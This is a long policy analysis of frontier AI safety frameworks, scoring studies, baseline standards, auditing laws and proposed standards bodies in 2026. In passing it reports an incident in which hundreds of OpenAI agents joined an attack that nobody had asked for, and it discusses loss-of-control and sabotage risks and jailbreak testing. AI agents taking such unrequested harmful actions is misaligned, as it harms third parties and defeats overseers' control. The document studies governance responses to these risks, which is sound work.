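Some of the weakest areas are among the most important. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No framework set a measurable standard for how well safeguards must prevent misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so Apollo Research's 2026 terms at OpenAI went further on this point than any of these policies.

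The result for common practice also depends on which companies are included. If the six Seoul signatories without a framework were each counted as zero, the median would fall from 18% to 13.5%. The median for the five developers that the researchers consider to be at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) would be 21%. A standards body that used common practice would first have to decide which companies to include, and companies with weak policies would have an interest in making the list long.

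### What the scores can't measure

The study grades only what companies wrote, so it could give a low score to a company with excellent private procedures or a high score to one that ignores its promises. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, even though its framework promised to share evaluation results.

The criteria also mostly measure whether a commitment exists, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold it had set far too high. Of the 65 top scores, 16 belonged to companies outside the frontier five. Those companies may have good ideas, or may find it easy to promise precautions for dangerous models because they don't have any such models. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

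Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Two frameworks also changed during the study. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and stopped naming the internal councils responsible for safety. The study found no clear justification for these changes. A baseline tied to the best current text could weaken in the same way, without any decision by the standards body.

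The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that also considers conduct, including safety research and model cards. The institute rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI's researchers put Meta one point ahead because its written commitments are more explicit. Either ranking could be right for its purpose. A regulator that wants to enforce promises needs to know how precise they are, but a customer may care more about what the company does.

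Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compare AI developers' frameworks with international standards but do not score them. The standards require top management to take responsibility for risk, with a separate body to oversee it. They also require companies to commit enough resources, which most frameworks barely mention. But the frameworks are stronger on reporting serious incidents and on outside testing, so a baseline copied from the general standards would omit some of the most useful practices AI developers have introduced.

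All three assessments agree that developers haven't shown how their precautions would keep the most serious risks acceptably low. In the index's winter 2025 edition, the Institute's reviewers gave no company better than a D for existential safety. The Oxford comparison and the 65-criteria study both found that companies don't connect their thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm. Those two studies aren't fully independent, because members of SaferAI worked on both.

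### Early practices and false confidence

Low scores could mean that the frameworks are useful first drafts, or that companies are relying on plans that don't work. Karnofsky argued for treating the frameworks as first drafts (*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, 2024). He wrote that mature risk management could take decades, and that neither halting AI until then nor leaving it unregulated looked appealing or realistic. He proposed that companies instead release early, imperfect practices and improve them through use, as they do with software. He thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour than about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually answer the open questions.

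Collman, Rogero and Brewer, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), take the opposite view in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The three write for themselves, not for MIRI as a whole. They object that companies list the dangers they can foresee and then behave as if the list were complete. Mature industries assume they have missed something. The petroleum industry, for example, investigates near misses partly to turn unknown risks into documented ones.

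One proposal is for companies to estimate the chance that nobody anticipates a dangerous capability, that tests miss it, or that safeguards fail, and then to estimate the risk that remains. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability. There is a 10% chance that nobody thought to test for it, a 10% chance that a test would miss it, and a 5% chance that the safeguards would fail even if the company knew about it. A company that considers only its safeguards would put the risk of failure at 5%. But the chance that at least one of the three steps fails is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 23%.

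Both sides accept that the frameworks are incomplete. They disagree about whether companies can safely keep building more capable models while they improve them. Learning through use works when mistakes are small enough to survive and visible enough to correct. A filter that blocks too few biology questions on a closed model may meet those conditions, but a model that escapes human control, or one whose weights anyone can download, is much less likely to. Collman and colleagues think that creating superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so in their view there may be no chance to revise the framework afterwards. Even someone who puts that risk far lower should want it quantified, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a revision has made the framework safer.

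### What happened to the commitments in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is the best test of the two views so far, because GovAI reports that Karnofsky led it. The old policy required a pause if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new structure, which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

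Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

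GovAI also reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a real flaw, but another remedy would be to keep the pause and have an outside body decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

The record partly supports Karnofsky. The original policy led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and the idea later entered state law in California and New York, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. Anthropic also published detailed reasons for its changes, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. It revised the policy four more times by July.

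Frequent revision is a poor measure of improvement, however. In the new policy, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold or what safeguards the model would then need. This may be more honest than the old text, but it gives outsiders less to check. Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder, although he credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance.

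Anthropic has replaced some firm commitments with a published roadmap of goals, and it grades its own progress. In February it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific and useful, and the company met it early. But Anthropic chose the goal, did the comparison and judged the result, so the example shows that the company can improve its practices, but not that those practices are sufficient.

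The breaches of 2026 support MIRI's critics. The frameworks did little to provide for finding unfamiliar risks, and then hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for. Companies did learn from the attack. They tightened containment, wrote safety cases for training and let in outside evaluators. They were able to do this because the damage was limited, partly by luck.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in late November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. On either account, Anthropic slowed down without any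 assurance that its rivals would, something it had declined to promise.

The delay shows that a written policy may reveal little about what a company actually does. It also shows why good conduct can't replace a rule, since Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that a practice is possible and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. This kind of competition is the strongest argument for relying on the best existing practice, and it may work well for visible, affordable measures, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to accept a long delay. Amodei now wants legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly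 more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic is trying out a waiting period of 14 days.

### When a low baseline is worse than none

A weak shared standard still helps if the worst developers improve their safeguards to meet it and the others keep theirs unchanged. It can do harm if careful developers treat it as permission to do less. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and their safeguards leave 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% of the risk that each model would pose without safeguards. A new standard lets each developer leave up to 20%.

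| Situation | Risk left by each developer | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 1, 2, 5, 20, 40 | 68 | 40 |
| Only the weakest developer changes | 1, 2, 5, 20, 20 | 48 | 20 |
| The two strongest also relax to the minimum | 20, 20, 5, 20, 20 | 85 | 20 |
| Everyone relaxes to the minimum | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 20 |

For misuse, the highest figure matters most if attackers can easily switch to the least protected model, and even a low baseline halves it. For loss of control, the total matters more because every developer's model is a separate source of danger. In this example, the standard makes the total worse as soon as the two strongest developers relax their safeguards. A low baseline may therefore be worthwhile against misuse but dangerous for loss of control, where the frameworks are also weakest.

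A low baseline can also do harm by reassuring people, because customers and politicians may stop asking questions once a company has a certificate. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice, but only after an accident and a lawsuit, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Graded levels would give careful developers less reason to relax than a single minimum standard would. As with RAND's security levels, every company would have to meet the lowest level, and more capable models would need higher ones. Each company's level would be public, so a developer that did more than the minimum would still get credit for it. But companies would have an incentive to argue that their models fell just below the next capability threshold, so someone else would have to decide whether they did.

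Scheduled revision would correct a baseline that starts too low. For example, the standards body could review the baseline every six months and make a practice compulsory once two leading developers had used it successfully for a year, unless the body published a reason not to. It could lower a requirement only if evidence showed that the requirement was unnecessary or harmful, so developers couldn't weaken the baseline by abandoning their own policies or ceasing to comply.

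Developers might refuse to be the second to adopt an expensive practice. The body should therefore also be able to require methods that independent researchers have shown to work, as the EU's "state of the art" standard allows. Each edition could list its unanswered questions, as Karnofsky suggested, and estimate the risk they leave, as MIRI's critics want.

No developer would yet be able to meet some of the requirements. The standard should state them anyway and restrict the most dangerous models until someone can meet them, because otherwise the hardest risks would have no baseline. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations already follow this approach. They call for a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this requirement but won't guarantee it, and says it can't commit to all the recommendations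 while its rivals are free to ignore them. A baseline that also bound those rivals would remove Anthropic's main reason for refusing.

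## Who writes the standards and what gives them force

A baseline standard binds a developer's rivals only if somebody has the authority to set it and companies that ignore it face penalties. Committees of specialists write most technical standards, and legislators or regulators later decide whether anyone has to follow them.

### From a technical paper to a penalty

One practice from the section on capability tests is that testers shouldn't tune their prompts on the tasks they use for the final score. The table traces that practice from research to enforcement.

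| Stage | What happens to the practice | Who decides | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Experiments show that tuning on the final tasks inflates scores | Researchers | Few testers read the paper |
| Guidance | An institute recommends a separate final set | Government institutes and industry groups | Developers ignore the advice |
| Consensus standard | The advice becomes a requirement, with a minimum number of tasks | Committees of companies, officials and academics | Members can't agree on the number |
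| Reference in law | A law accepts or requires the standard | Legislators and regulators | The law mentions standards but requires none |
| Audit | An outsider checks which tasks the testers used | Auditors | The developer withholds the logs |
| Penalty | A developer that broke the rule pays a fine or has to delay a release | Regulators and courts | The fine is smaller than the profit from breaking the rule |

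The practice reached the guidance stage in the International Network's guide of July 2026, and most practices for frontier AI have got no further. Turning guidance into a requirement is harder than it looks because the wording has to change. ISO's drafting rules use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. An auditor can't fail a company for departing from "typically 20% to 30%", but could fail it for keeping back 12 tasks if a standard required 43.

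Some standards gain force without a law that applies to everyone. A RAND study of security for frontier AI describes four possible arrangements. A government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, or allow only compliant developers to sell to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with government help. The purchasing option is attractive because a government can set conditions on what it buys more easily than it can regulate a whole market, but it doesn't bind developers that don't want government customers.

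### The slow route

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint committee, in which national standards bodies vote. A proposal goes through working drafts, committee drafts and two rounds of formal voting. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication.

On that timetable, work on a frontier AI standard published in December 2026 would have started in December 2023. Anthropic's safety policy was then three months old, and OpenAI was just publishing its own. No developer had yet conceded that its models might substantially help someone carry out a biological attack, and nobody had investigated hundreds of agents breaking into another company. The drafters could have added these developments later, but each major addition means more debate and possibly another vote.

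In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. Those standards don't cover the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so a harmonised standard for these will probably take even longer.

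The slow route gives small countries and companies a chance to object, and a legislature can point to the result without appearing to endorse one company's policy. It works well for matters that change slowly, such as vocabulary, record-keeping or the contents of an incident report, but very badly for jailbreak tests.

### Quicker routes

Government institutes can publish within months, faster than formal standards bodies, because they don't need a consensus. The UK's AI Security Institute announced its work on best practice in October 2026. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it hopes the practices will later inform formal technical standards and that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

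China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) after versions in 2024 and 2025. The new edition has appendices on grading risks and on managing risks from AI agents, and its preface warns that AI's self-improvement could outpace people's ability to foresee and control it.

Industry bodies can also move quickly. The June dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed that there was no agreed scale of severity, and the Frontier Model Forum has since published a draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The draft scores each of four components from zero to three. The problem was narrow, and every member wanted to solve it. A limit on how much risk members may take would probably go more slowly, since some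 of them would have to give something up.

A law could fix the duty and let a technical body update the test for meeting it. For example, a statute could require safeguards to withstand "the current reference attacks" and name the body that maintains the list of those attacks. The list would stay up to date, but whoever controlled it could tighten or weaken the law without a vote in the legislature. The law should therefore also require open consultation and published reasons for each change.

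### What the laws demand

| Law | Main date | Evidence it demands | Where standards come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Model evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports and security | Developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report before deployment and incident reports | The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating standards |
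| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit of compliance | Auditors will need criteria for what counts as compliance |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compulsory registration of auditors from 1 January 2029 | Nothing new from developers | Auditors' procedures must refer to applicable standards |

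The EU AI Act's rules for "systemic risk" presume that a model is covered if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act doesn't prescribe which tests developers must run. A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must find another way to show that it complies. Enterprise DNA (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and under the Act the higher figure applies.

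SB 53 has a higher compute threshold. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires these developers to follow their own published frameworks, but not to meet any particular outside standard. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

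SB 53 makes the promises in a company's safety framework legally binding, whatever they are. This is useful when the promises are precise, but it also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", because a vague promise is hard to break. A law that set its own minimum requirements would remove much of the advantage of being vague.

New York's law follows the same approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer who surveys the new requirements in *United States*. Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

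The penalties differ widely. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes' revenue. A $1 million fine won't persuade a company to accept a delay that costs it hundreds of millions, but bad publicity, lawsuits or an order to stop using a model might.

Developers can already use one document to satisfy several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. This saves work and brings the two regimes closer together, but it can't make different developers' evidence comparable while each company chooses its own tests.

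### California's auditors and the expert report

SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors. AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law to register. Auditors will also have to submit an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST, and keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 sets up a voluntary higher tier of government-approved "independent verification organisations".

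Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, which gives developers some reason to buy one. Nine days after signing, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the work. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register.

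The same order asked a group of experts whether California should go further. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, to 16 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the emergency services office and outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

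The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set the baseline. Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess developers throughout training and deployment, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The report therefore assigns the job of defining an adequate audit but leaves the detailed tests for later. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations, including that officials themselves consider assigning auditors to companies and that developers have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident.

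The state could also order a developer to shut down a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. This suits an emergency because the harm might occur before a hearing ended. None of this is law yet, but legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

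Compulsory audits may be superficial even if the law is well drafted. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits for show. Both could be right if the law requires companies to fix what auditors find, because outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves, as O'Shaughnessy's colleague Miranda Bogen argues in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

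### Washington's voluntary approach

The federal government has mostly issued guidance. Its main technical body for frontier AI is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center helped write the containment practices of October 2026, which are voluntary.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 telling agencies to design a framework for testing models before release. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains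 hidden*. An unpublished framework can still produce useful tests, but other developers, states and countries can't adopt it as a standard.

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of 29 September, which added promises from the companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open the possibility of regulation. The signatories accepted the idea of an outside check, but not a limit that an auditor could find they had exceeded or a penalty for refusing the audit.

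Several proposals in Congress would go further:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review models for up to 60 days before release. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.
- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it.
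- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Anthropic's own draft bill would require reviews by registered evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

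Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. That would prevent a repeat of the sudden restrictions on Fable 5, which hurt Anthropic. It would also put a heavy burden of proof on the government, which would have to show a near-term risk of a particular kind and size, probably with evidence that only the developer holds.

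The argument over state AI laws is about when federal rules should replace them as well as who should have the power to regulate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. One definition of a dangerous model would be better than fifty, but a federal law could abolish state duties immediately and leave the federal tests for later. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules specifies the override of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends. Congress could avoid a gap by letting state laws lapse only once the matching federal standard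 is in force.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told WFTV (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*) that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, so a strict law is far from certain.

### The industry's Standards Authority

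In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a plan for an industry standards body with official backing. He modelled it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the body, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of selling a model in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the plan. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one for aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

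The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would have less authority. The Information's original September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, says that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that they had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

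SAFA would set qualifications for auditors and guidelines for reporting incidents, support outside organisations that test models, and define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. Its planners disagree about whether it should also test models itself. Some think the government's centre lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

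The comparison between SAFA and FINRA fails on enforcement, because nobody has set out what powers SAFA would have. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal regulator approves its rules. A developer that disliked SAFA's rules could leave. SAFA could still usefully write a common test or incident form, which members would gain from sharing, but it would be much less able to stop a member from releasing a profitable model.

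### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would have the government define the danger. The published text names no author or sponsor. Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

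The proposal copies the levels that American authorities use for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A common scale would keep two developers from reaching opposite verdicts on equally capable models. The agencies involved also know things about weapons and attackers that companies don't.

AI models are harder to sort than germs, though, because a germ's properties are fairly stable, while a model's level could change when somebody builds a better harness or gives it more computing time. The agencies would need to specify how hard testers must try before assigning a low level, and reassess models after release. Six months is enough to publish provisional levels, but probably not enough to develop the missing tests for agents and laboratory uplift. The penalties also need work, because the proposal's section on them mainly concerns AI for high-risk military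 and intelligence missions. It is less clear what would happen to the developer of a civilian chatbot with inadequate safeguards.

### Who should do which job

| | Industry-led | Government-led | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SAFA as planned | The hazard-level proposal | Hassabis's plan or California's recommendations |
| Expertise | Knows the models best | Knows more about weapons and attackers, but has fewer AI specialists | Can combine the two |
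| Speed | Months, when members' interests agree | Months for guidance, often years for binding rules | Can update tests without changing the law |
| Independence | Members judge themselves | Free of company funding, but exposed to politics and lobbying | Depends on who pays and appoints the testers |
| Enforcement | Expulsion and publicity | Fines, licences and orders to stop | The state acts on the private body's findings |

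Supporters of an industry body can point out that it could start next month, staffed by people who understand the newest models. Congress may take several generations of models to act, and rules written without developers' expertise could require the wrong tests. The government also acted clumsily in June, when it restricted two models over one narrow jailbreak without any published scale for judging the jailbreak's severity.

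The case for government standards is that only a government can compel a company that refuses to join, and that elected officials have a better claim than executives to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the American AI Security Act, says outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. These gaps matter most for biological and nuclear weapons, where a good test may require classified knowledge.

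Mixed models are meant to keep both advantages, but they can give a private body public power with little supervision. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers could shop among rating agencies for the rating they wanted, and investors relied on the result. California's idea of assigning auditors would prevent that kind of shopping.

Separating the kinds of standard makes it easier to decide who should set each one. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, so a government should set the limit and hold the power to stop a model. How many attempts a test needs and which harness draws out a model's abilities are technical questions, which a specialist body can answer, and revise its answers to, more quickly than a government can. Developers should give that body evidence and challenge its drafts, but they shouldn't hold a majority of its votes.

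### Capture, competition law and small developers

Companies can sway a standard by recruiting a minority of the voters. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organisation, publishes an electrical code that state and local governments routinely adopt into law. In 1980 it voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that governments' later adoption of the code did not make the steel company that led the effort immune from competition law.

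Standards for frontier AI are open to subtler influence because so few people understand the technology. Three of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office. SAFA's candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include METR's founder and a government adviser who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. None of this shows that anyone is biased, and excluding everyone with industry experience would leave very few experts. A standards body could instead publish its members' financial interests, pay for independent experts to attend meetings, and record who asked for each change.

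Competition law also limits what rivals may agree among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a test method is unlikely to violate it, but if three leading developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court could treat that as an agreement to restrict output. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Developers that want to slow down together would therefore face less legal risk under a rule that the government sets or closely supervises, which is another reason for SAFA's founders to want federal oversight.

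Rules can protect large companies from competition even when nobody intends it. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year whatever a company's size, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 1% for one earning $500 million. Most proposals exempt small companies for this reason. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

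But attackers don't care how much revenue a model's developer earns. A small company could fine-tune a powerful open-weight model on dangerous biology and fall outside all of these rules. The rules would match the danger more closely if they required a cheap screening test for any model above a modest level of general ability and imposed expensive duties only for models that do badly. Public funding could cover the screening.

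Open-weight developers face a different difficulty because they can't meet some requirements, however much they spend. California's experts want developers of large systems to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. Nobody can do that for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a rule deserves suspicion because closed developers would profit from it, but the difference in risk is real. A fairer rule would let an open-weight developer meet the same risk limit through tests on a modified copy of the model, as described earlier.

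### Obstacles to international agreement

Other governments are no longer waiting for the United States to act. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes Australia's plan, announced on 10 November, to make safety standards compulsory for any frontier AI company that operates there. A new regulator would enforce the standards, and the plan also includes rapid notification of incidents. The government released the findings of its review of the OpenAI agent's breach on the same day. It hasn't yet said which models the standards would cover or how large the penalties would be.

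Britain wants international agreement through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes a "Manchester Compact" that would keep AI under human control, tell governments and the public about risks, and let independent experts check developers. Nearly 30 countries also support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Governments can agree to such principles fairly easily because the principles don't specify how strong the tests and safeguards must be.

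Access to the models is a harder problem, because the leading American companies can choose who tests them and Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements. In September the institute published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since announced that the institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Voluntary access could be lost again, so it is a poor basis for an international standard.

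Access to a market can provide more leverage than an international agreement. The EU can require evidence from anyone who sells there, and Canada's ambassador to the United Nations has suggested that medium-sized countries and California pool their economic influence in the same way. O'Shaughnessy expects that creating an international framework will be very hard until the United States has its own. He is probably right about a full treaty, but a demanding rule in one large market can spread without one, because developers already write single documents to cover several jurisdictions.

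That leverage is weakest over developers that publish their weights. Hassabis wants his standards to cover every frontier model, wherever it was developed, but he doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to models, and a company that gives its weights away may not need the American market. Elon Musk has proposed that American and leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would be motivated to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them and to learn whatever they could about the model.

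Secret test material makes it hard for countries to accept each other's results. If the American and British institutes each keep their questions secret, neither can tell whether the other's test is as strict as its own.

The two institutes could compare their verdicts instead of their questions. Suppose both test whether the same ten models are above a danger threshold, and they reach the same verdict on nine. The agreement rate is 90%, but with only ten models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. A high agreement rate could also mislead if most of the models were obviously harmless, so the institutes should choose models close to the threshold. Laboratories in other fields already compare their measurements by testing identical samples. To do the same for AI, the institutes would need developers, and the governments that control access to their models, to let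 them both test the same versions.
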